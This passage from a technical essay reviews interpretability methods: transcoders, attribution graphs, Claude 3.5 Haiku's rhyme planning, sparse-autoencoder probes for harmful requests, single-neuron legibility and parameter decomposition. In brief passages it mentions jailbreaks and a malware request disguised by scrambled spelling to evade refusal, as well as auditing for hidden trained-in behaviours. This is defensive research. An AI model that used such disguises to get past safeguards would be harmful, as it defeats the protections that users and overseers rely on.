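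A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has the same form as an SAE, but its features stand in for the MLP's neurons. If feature $s$ writes the direction $d_s$ into the residual stream and a later feature $t$ reads the direction $e_t$, the direct connection between them is the fixed number $d_s^\top e_t$, much like the connection between two directions in *Zoom In*. A transcoder feature is closer to an atom of computation than an SAE feature is, because it specifies both when it fires and what it does when it fires.

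In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to whole models. Their cross-layer transcoder lets a feature contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features and the predicted MLP output are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

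JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The substitute is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with a version that had 10 million features. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of a set of prompts, chosen from those that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values in the original model.

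With these corrections, the substitute exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt, and the input to each feature becomes a sum of contributions. A source feature with activation $a_s$ contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$ to feature $t$, where the weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear path from $s$ to $t$. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted word. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm prunes the graph to about a tenth of its nodes while keeping about 80% of the behaviour it explains, and researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

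### Planning a rhyme

The best-known example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might simply write a sensible line and look for a rhyme when it reaches the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find this. Instead, the graph for the word "rabbit" led back to the line break, before the second line had begun:

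1. The "it" at the end of the first line activates features for words that rhyme with it.
2. At the line break, these features activate others for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. While the model writes the line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which make the word "like" more probable.
4. Just before the final word, the "rabbit" features promote other features that raise the score of "rabbit" as the next token.

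The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested the account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Injecting a "green" feature found in another poem steered the line towards "green". These changes worked only at the line break. The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about "a timid hare", so the feature may carry some of the word's meaning as well as its sound or spelling.

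The interventions are good evidence that a representation of the final word exists in advance and shapes the rest of the line, but they don't confirm every arrow in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues held early layers at their altered values, which guarantees that some effects between features will agree with the graph, so they gave most weight to changes in what the model wrote. They also found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder missed the relevant features.

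*What's the plan?* (2026) compared implicit planning across several language models and found circuits that parallel those in Haiku.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

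Error nodes are one reason, because they have no inputs and any path that reaches one stops there. The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and unusual text makes the problem much worse. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

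The graphs also take attention patterns as given. In a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction. It omits how the model matched the second "Aunt" to the first, which is the interesting part of an induction head.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. An attention score multiplies a vector at one position by a vector at another, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

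$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i\,g_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j.$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the strengths of the features at the attending and attended positions, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. The formula leaves out bias and error terms. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads matched both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from what these heads could match, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts.

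The score for one position doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, though, because softmax makes that attention depend on the scores of all the other positions. Explaining why a head attends to "Sally" may require knowing why it didn't attend to other positions, and the researchers still had to look for such effects by hand. They also had to switch from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream, which lost the linear connections through MLP layers.

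A harder problem is that the substitute may produce the right activations by a different computation from the original's. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over subsequent layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained separately for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other through the network. The cross-layer version did not show this because it had collapsed the chain into its earliest features. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week project, reproduced the problem in a toy model whose true circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the model's multi-step calculation with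 a sum of one-step shortcuts, which are easier to read but did not match the true circuit. The usual sparsity penalties could encourage this.

Graphs for single prompts are also a retreat from the programme's original aim of reading circuits from weights, which would hold for every input. Superposition makes that difficult. In the two-feature toy model,

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

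and the entries of −1 connect two features that have nothing to do with each other. They are a side effect of sharing a dimension. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, called such weights a central issue for anyone who wants to describe a model's circuits in general, and wrote that avoiding them was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. On a single prompt most features are inactive, so most of the spurious connections drop out.

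### Google DeepMind's negative results

Researchers had no list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test that did not need one. They reasoned that if SAEs find the concepts a model uses, then SAE features should be useful for some practical task.

Smith and colleagues chose to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. These included requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The standard tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations fitted to labelled examples. They expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

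| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| All activations | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar data |
| One SAE feature | Failed to fit even the training data |
| About 20 SAE features | Good on familiar data, distinctly worse on unfamiliar data |

Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs did help the team notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. But the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because of this experiment and disappointing results elsewhere. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be "a game-changer for interpretability" and doubted whether a model's "true concepts" exist.

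Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe. Another reader pointed out that the model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the labellers', in which case an SAE could capture the model's concept accurately and still score worse. A member of the DeepMind team replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

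The team also found that a probe on the SAE's entire reconstruction did significantly worse on unfamiliar data than a probe on the original activations. This probe had no limit on the number of features it could use, so its worse performance shows that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent that was present in the layer.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), a position paper, proposed that the mixed results for SAEs depend on whether researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control. When they do, a method trained on examples of that concept has an advantage and tends to beat SAEs. In a collection of 113 classification tasks, for instance, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than ones built directly on the model's activations. SAEs have succeeded at finding concepts that nobody had specified. This division of labour is sensible,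 but SAEs can suggest useful hypotheses even if their features aren't the network's own units.

### How researchers use these tools in 2026

Attribution graphs have spread well beyond Anthropic. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, reports that several groups have re-implemented the method and that an open-source library supports models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In their survey of November 2026, Barez and colleagues treat SAEs and transcoders as standard methods but devote a section to how SAEs fail. Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and some don't activate in cases they should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. Different training runs can also produce different dictionaries.

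Ameisen and colleagues had found a related problem in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that it completes with "during". A general feature for saying "during" should be active on all twelve, but they found none that was. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features, so what counts as a single part depends partly on the size of the transcoder.

The standard of evidence has also risen. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reproduce most of a layer's activity even when most of its directions are wrong, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that those directions are the network's parts.

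## Are single neurons already the parts?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they had given up on interpreting single neurons. *Zoom In* did much to discourage them by reporting two observations about InceptionV1. In October 2026, a co-author of the essay argued that both observations were mistaken.

### The cat neuron and the car circuit

Neuron 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues adjusted an image to excite the neuron as much as possible, they got eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

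Neurons with several meanings make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher can't consider any of them alone.

The other observation was about how such mixtures arise. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network already had a clean car detector, Olah and colleagues thought the mixing was in some sense deliberate. In this original example of superposition, cars and dogs seldom appear together, so the network could keep both signals in the same neurons and separate them later.

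The explanation implies that something later in the network separates them. Suppose a car excites three dog neurons, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, by 1 each, while any single dog excites only one of them. A later neuron that computes

$$\max(0,\; d_1 + d_2 + d_3 - 2)$$

outputs 1 for a car and 0 for a dog. If the network hides cars among its dog neurons, some later neuron should have weights roughly like these.

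Single neurons looked even less promising as the parts of language models. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, cites two results from 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to explain neurons automatically, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

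### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

Neurons also did badly in comparisons with SAEs, partly because researchers used the MLP layer's outputs instead of its neurons' activations, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The activations are the numbers in the middle of the layer, between its two sets of weighted sums. The nonlinearity makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, but not with the individual numbers in the layer's output.

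The team tested both choices on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. The researchers ranked every unit by its estimated effect on this score, kept the top ones as the circuit $C$, and replaced the activation of every other unit with its average. They then calculated

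$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps everything else, so a good circuit scores close to 0. If the whole model prefers the right verb by 4, the fully averaged model by 0, and the circuit alone by 3.8, then faithfulness is 0.95. If removing the circuit leaves a preference of 0.2, completeness is 0.05.

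For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues chose circuits using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 more. Using the activations instead of the layer's outputs made circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still did slightly better, until the researchers changed how they estimated each unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two versions of the sentence. It is slow and can be noisy in deep networks. Their replacement, called RelP, freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the current sentence, so that one backward pass is enough. It scores a neuron by

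$$\Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences. With this method, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched the SAEs. The final tests used the original model, and neurons have no reconstruction error to patch up.

That removes one of the main arguments for SAEs, but it doesn't make the circuit readable. When Arora and colleagues also tested the connections, they started from the 1,000 most important neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. That is too many for a person to follow to find out how a model chooses between "have" and "has". They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

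Their second experiment looks more like an explanation. They asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoders. Tracing picked out 257 important neurons. The team labelled these with automatic descriptions produced in 2024 by the research lab Transluce, which had generated 20 candidates for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. The team then selected 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

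Changing the strength of the neurons in a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, produced the capitals of other states. Changing just one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. These interventions are good evidence that the selected neurons matter. The match with Haiku is weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew which groups to look for and left out the other 234 neurons.

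### A second look at InceptionV1

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes the much broader claim that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and starts with the two old examples.

The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone) describes the new analysis in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). ImageNet, the collection of photographs used for training, is full of cats and dogs, so the original method of generating images to excite a neuron could raise its activation by adding whiskers and fur that were not the main thing it detected. Cammarata's team constrained the images to excite the neuron the way real photographs do. They also looked for what suppresses the neuron most.

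On this reading, the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all excite it. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. This reading contradicts the statement in *Zoom In* that the neuron's inputs have nothing in common. The fireboat is better evidence than the cats and cars, because nobody would have listed it among the neuron's meanings beforehand. The best test would be the one the curve detectors passed, which used drawings that varied only the shape. A V-shape detector should respond to a plain drawing of a V.

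The supposed dog neurons turned out to respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, including cars seen from the front. The car signal passes through these neurons to later circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata writes that nothing in the network uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to represent the car, so the network has no counterpart to the neuron in the formula above. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second with the right structure.

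If that holds up, the founding example of superposition is not actually a case of it. Superposition could still occur elsewhere, since the hypothesis later gained support from toy models and language models, and Cammarata's rereading of one circuit doesn't affect that evidence.

### How a neuron might grow

Cammarata still has to explain why many neurons respond to things that look unrelated. His explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, is that a neuron starts with one meaning and extends during training to neighbouring meanings, then from those to others. He describes a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

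Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which meanings share a neuron. Under superposition, two features can share a neuron simply because they rarely occur at the same time, and many other pairings would have worked almost as well. A researcher who knows one of the neuron's meanings can therefore infer very little about the others. Under recursive generalization, every new meaning is close to one the neuron already has, so a chain of related meanings connects them all.

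Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron that begins with rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in fields of flowers, and ends at broccoli. But with enough such steps, one could connect almost any two pictures, so an explanation constructed afterwards is weak evidence. Observing the neuron at successive stages of training gives much better evidence, because it shows whether the intermediate meanings appear in the right order. Cammarata says he has now watched neurons grow and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. His measurements cover only the neurons he followed, and it is still a conjecture that the same process explains most apparent mixtures in most networks.

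### InceptionV1 with better architecture

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed to the early researchers to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. He judged 99–100% of the new version's last-layer neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A smaller network might have one neuron for cars in general, whereas a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

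He concludes that the mess in the original came from an ordinary failure to learn well, and that poor tools made it look worse. The retrained network shows that a good image classifier can have legible neurons throughout, but because it is a different network, it can't establish by itself what caused the mess in the original. The original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. His evidence there is that the least legible neurons he could find had expanded to respond to reasonably related features.

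Another experiment was designed to force superposition. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata reduced InceptionV1's layer mixed3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The network has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass the narrow layer. Each of the ten neurons was interpretable but represented a broader feature. One neuron for curves and rings replaced detectors for ten separate orientations, and two others covered round shapes. The superposition hypothesis seems to predict instead that unrelated features would share the ten neurons.

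This test is less severe than it looks. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues packed features together only when the features were rare. Curves are in nearly every photograph, so a defender of superposition could have predicted this result too. Rare items, such as the names of obscure people in a language model, would be a better test. In 2024, Gorton also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find curve detectors in InceptionV1 that appear in no single neuron. Cammarata could reply with his finding that SAE features respond several times more broadly than the neurons they are supposed to untangle. But broad features in one dictionary do not explain away a curve detector that fills a gap between two neurons.

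### Counting the jobs of a neuron

For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in a modern language model can have a positive or a negative activation, and he treats the two signs, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

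These percentages depend heavily on how one counts. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether these neurons have one function or several depends on how weak an activation must be for the researcher to ignore it, and on how broadly the researcher defines a single function. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in some smaller samples, about 97% of the neurons he examined were not arbitrary mixtures.

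The results also depend on the tools. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the software analysed only earlier text, and these activations came just before the word "boat". Cammarata advises against treating any of these figures as precise, and says he included one partly because early readers felt lost without it.

The model, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the 1.7% score in 2023 and the 90% score in 2026, so the rise doesn't measure how much cleaner neurons have become. In 2023, an automatic explanation had to predict a neuron's activations well. In 2026, the activations only had to look as if they belonged together, which is easier.

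### Modern neurons and their modes

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers is divided into many smaller ones, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

The neurons in this model are SwiGLU neurons, which do more than a ReLU neuron. Each takes two weighted sums of its input $x$, a gate and a value, and multiplies them:

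$$h = \text{SiLU}(g^\top x)\,(u^\top x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds $h$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream.

| Gate $g^\top x$ | Value $u^\top x$ | Activation $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
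| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

A neuron activates strongly only when its gate is open, and the sign of the activation then depends on the value. Positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions and can occur in quite different texts. A researcher who groups them together will see a neuron with two unrelated meanings.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how much weak activations matter by removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on every pass through the model. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations. It is little evidence for or against superposition, though, because a network that packs many features into few neurons also works best when few of those features are active at once.

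They then grouped each neuron's activations by circuit instead of by topic, tracing which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons it affected. Activations with similar circuits form a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

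This is a sensible way to define a neuron's job because it depends on what the network does with the neuron, not on whether a person thinks two texts are similar. Under this definition, a neuron with several modes has several jobs, even when each is easy to describe, so the useful unit might be the mode rather than the neuron.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested whether other models could use the descriptions:

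| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate its activation token by token when it fires strongly | Recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it |
| Write text that excites it | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The simulation test is the most informative. Removing a neuron raises the model's loss, and replacing it with a simulation based on its description reverses some of that increase. If the best possible replacement could reverse 8 units of the increase, a score of 73% means the simulation reversed about 5.8. Tigges and colleagues restricted the test to strong activations, where descriptions work best. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds, because random text rarely resembles the text that excites a neuron. For example, the label "Colorado" will separate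 passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to the whole American West.

An agent might also find a plausible description for something that isn't a meaningful part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues report that interpretability methods, including SAEs and some causal analyses, can also produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against a specific alternative.

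The obvious alternative to a neuron is a random direction in the same layer. An agent can look for a theme in the texts that activate that direction most, just as it can for a neuron. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons compute. The headline figures above cover only neurons, so they show that descriptions of neurons are useful but not how much of that usefulness is specific to neurons.

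### What a neuron adds

An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, whatever made it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted these output vectors by the words they promote. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

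One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about password-cracking software and on a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the output "John", for the program John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron is as strange a mixture as one that responds to cats and cars. Transluce's automatic description of it doesn't mention the name, because the description covers only when the neuron activates.

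Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is the most direct evidence that mixtures are less common than researchers had thought, and it comes from outside Goodfire. It doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes one concept in one context and a different one in another.

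Their third result is less favourable to the idea that single neurons are the parts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still interpret them, but no single neuron contains the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons selected by their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind found much the same for SAEs. Neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that had been added to a model by further training. Matching SAEs is a good result for neurons, because neurons are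 already part of the model, whereas an SAE is expensive to train.

### The critics

Cammarata's essay got an unusual amount of attention for interpretability research. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, and it also includes three sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

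Potts's word "hunch" fairly describes recursive generalization as a general law. It is less fair to the claim that neurons are easier to describe than researchers believed in 2023, because three groups have now reported evidence for that claim using different methods. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% seem far apart mainly because they measure different things. Someone could know the topic of nearly every neuron in a model and still have almost no idea how the model writes a proof or what makes it refuse a request.

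In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire studies but returned to the original reasons for reverse engineering transformers. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they wanted to explain harmful behaviour that nobody had expected, and perhaps to anticipate it in models that did not yet exist. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary text may fail in the unfamiliar situations that matter for this purpose. Even for the curve detectors, which researchers had studied for months, barely visible changes to a drawing sharply changed the activations.

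Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The small transformer that learned modular addition shows why this question is separate from whether single neurons are legible. Most of its neurons each followed a single frequency, so they would have done well in an audit like the one of Qwen3-32B, but the short formula described a whole cluster of neurons rather than any one of them.

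## Are the parts components of the weights?

The architecture of the modular addition network did not mark where each cluster of neurons began or ended. Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and their colleagues argue that researchers should look for such parts in a network's weights. SAEs and transcoders learn from activations, which are the inputs and outputs of each step of a computation, whereas the weights determine what the step does.

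The group set out the argument in January 2025, while at the safety organisation Apollo Research. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that knows the sky is blue. It may store this fact in many neurons scattered over several layers. But if all the network's weights form one long vector $\theta$, the share of each weight that serves the fact is a vector of the same length. Subtracting that vector should remove the fact and leave answers to unrelated questions unchanged. The whole network would then be a sum of such vectors, called parameter components:

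$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C.$$

This assumes that mechanisms add together in the weights. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity and say that only experiments can show whether it holds for realistic networks.

### Why the weights are not enough

There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, and even a very simple matrix shows the problem. The two-by-two identity matrix returns its input unchanged, and it splits into two pieces in more than one way:

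$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every piece here has rank one, so it computes a single number from the input and outputs a fixed vector multiplied by that number. Any other pair of perpendicular axes would give another valid split, and the matrix provides no basis for choosing one pair over another.

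Which split is better depends on the inputs. Suppose the network only ever receives multiples of (1, 0) or of (0, 1). The first split then needs only one piece for each input, because the other piece outputs zero. The second split needs both pieces every time, since (1, 0) becomes (½, ½) plus (½, −½). If the inputs were instead multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split would need only one piece for each input, and the first would need both. If inputs came from every direction, neither split would help, and it would make sense to leave the matrix whole.

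### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues turned this into a method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), with three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible, spanning few layers and having low rank. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then trains the most influential ones to reproduce that output without the rest.

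They tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer:

| Toy network | Expected components | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features stored in 2 dimensions, and 40 in 10 | One per feature | Almost exactly the right directions, but 7–11% too short |
| 100 functions computed by 50 neurons | One per function | Found, though some components did part of a second function's work |
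| The same task, with the neurons split between two layers | One per function, spanning both layers | Found, with more such mixtures |

The third result is the most distinctive, because no method that handles one layer at a time could have found a single component there. In the second network, Braun and colleagues also switched off half of the components at random. The output hardly changed if they spared the components that matched the active inputs, and became much worse if they did not. But this network's advantage may have come from noise in the task, so it is less certain that it contains 100 separate mechanisms.

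APD was impractical for larger networks. Each component had as many parameters as the whole network, and the researchers had to choose in advance how many components to use per input, on average. In the 100-function network, an average of 1.28 spread some functions over several components, while an average of 1 left more components computing two functions each.

### Random masks in place of attribution

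Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey dealt with both problems in June 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top.$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads along $\mathbf{v}_c$ and writes along $\mathbf{u}_c$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, a full-sized component takes about 2.4 million numbers to specify, and a subcomponent takes 3,840. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for computation in superposition.

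Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also drops the gradient estimates. It trains a second, smaller model to predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g$, a number between 0 and 1, on each input. It then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

with $r$ drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and trains the masked network to give the same output as the original. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always stays fully on. One with $g = 0$ can end up anywhere between on and off, so the output must not depend on it. A penalty on every $g$ rules out the trivial solution of marking everything as important.

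Partial and random removal matters because a decomposition can add up to the right weights and still be spurious. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes how. Take a large set of expert networks $P'_1, \dots, P'_C$, each good at one task and unrelated to the original network, and share out the difference between the original weights and their total:

$$P_c = P'_c + \frac{1}{C}\Big(\theta - \sum_{c'} P'_{c'}\Big).$$

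The components sum exactly to $\theta$, and one component is enough for each task, but we learn nothing from them about how the original network works. Random masks can detect this failure, because leaving the other experts partly on would ruin the output.

SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in all three kinds of toy network without shortening the components. It also recovered them in two harder cases where APD had failed, one of which had an identity matrix added in its hidden layer.

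### VPD and the adversary

The team, by then mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, extended parameter decomposition to a language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). They call the method adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD, because the initials APD were taken. Its main addition is an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the masks that damage the output most.

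Random masks miss rare but disastrous combinations. If half of 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents push an output up by 1 and the other half push it down by 1, they cancel when all are on. Random masks typically shift the output by about 3, but an adversary that keeps only the upward ones shifts it by 50. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they got decompositions in which some permitted set of masks made the model perform worse than random guessing.

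The full loss function has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Many important subcomponents on one input | 0.0002 |
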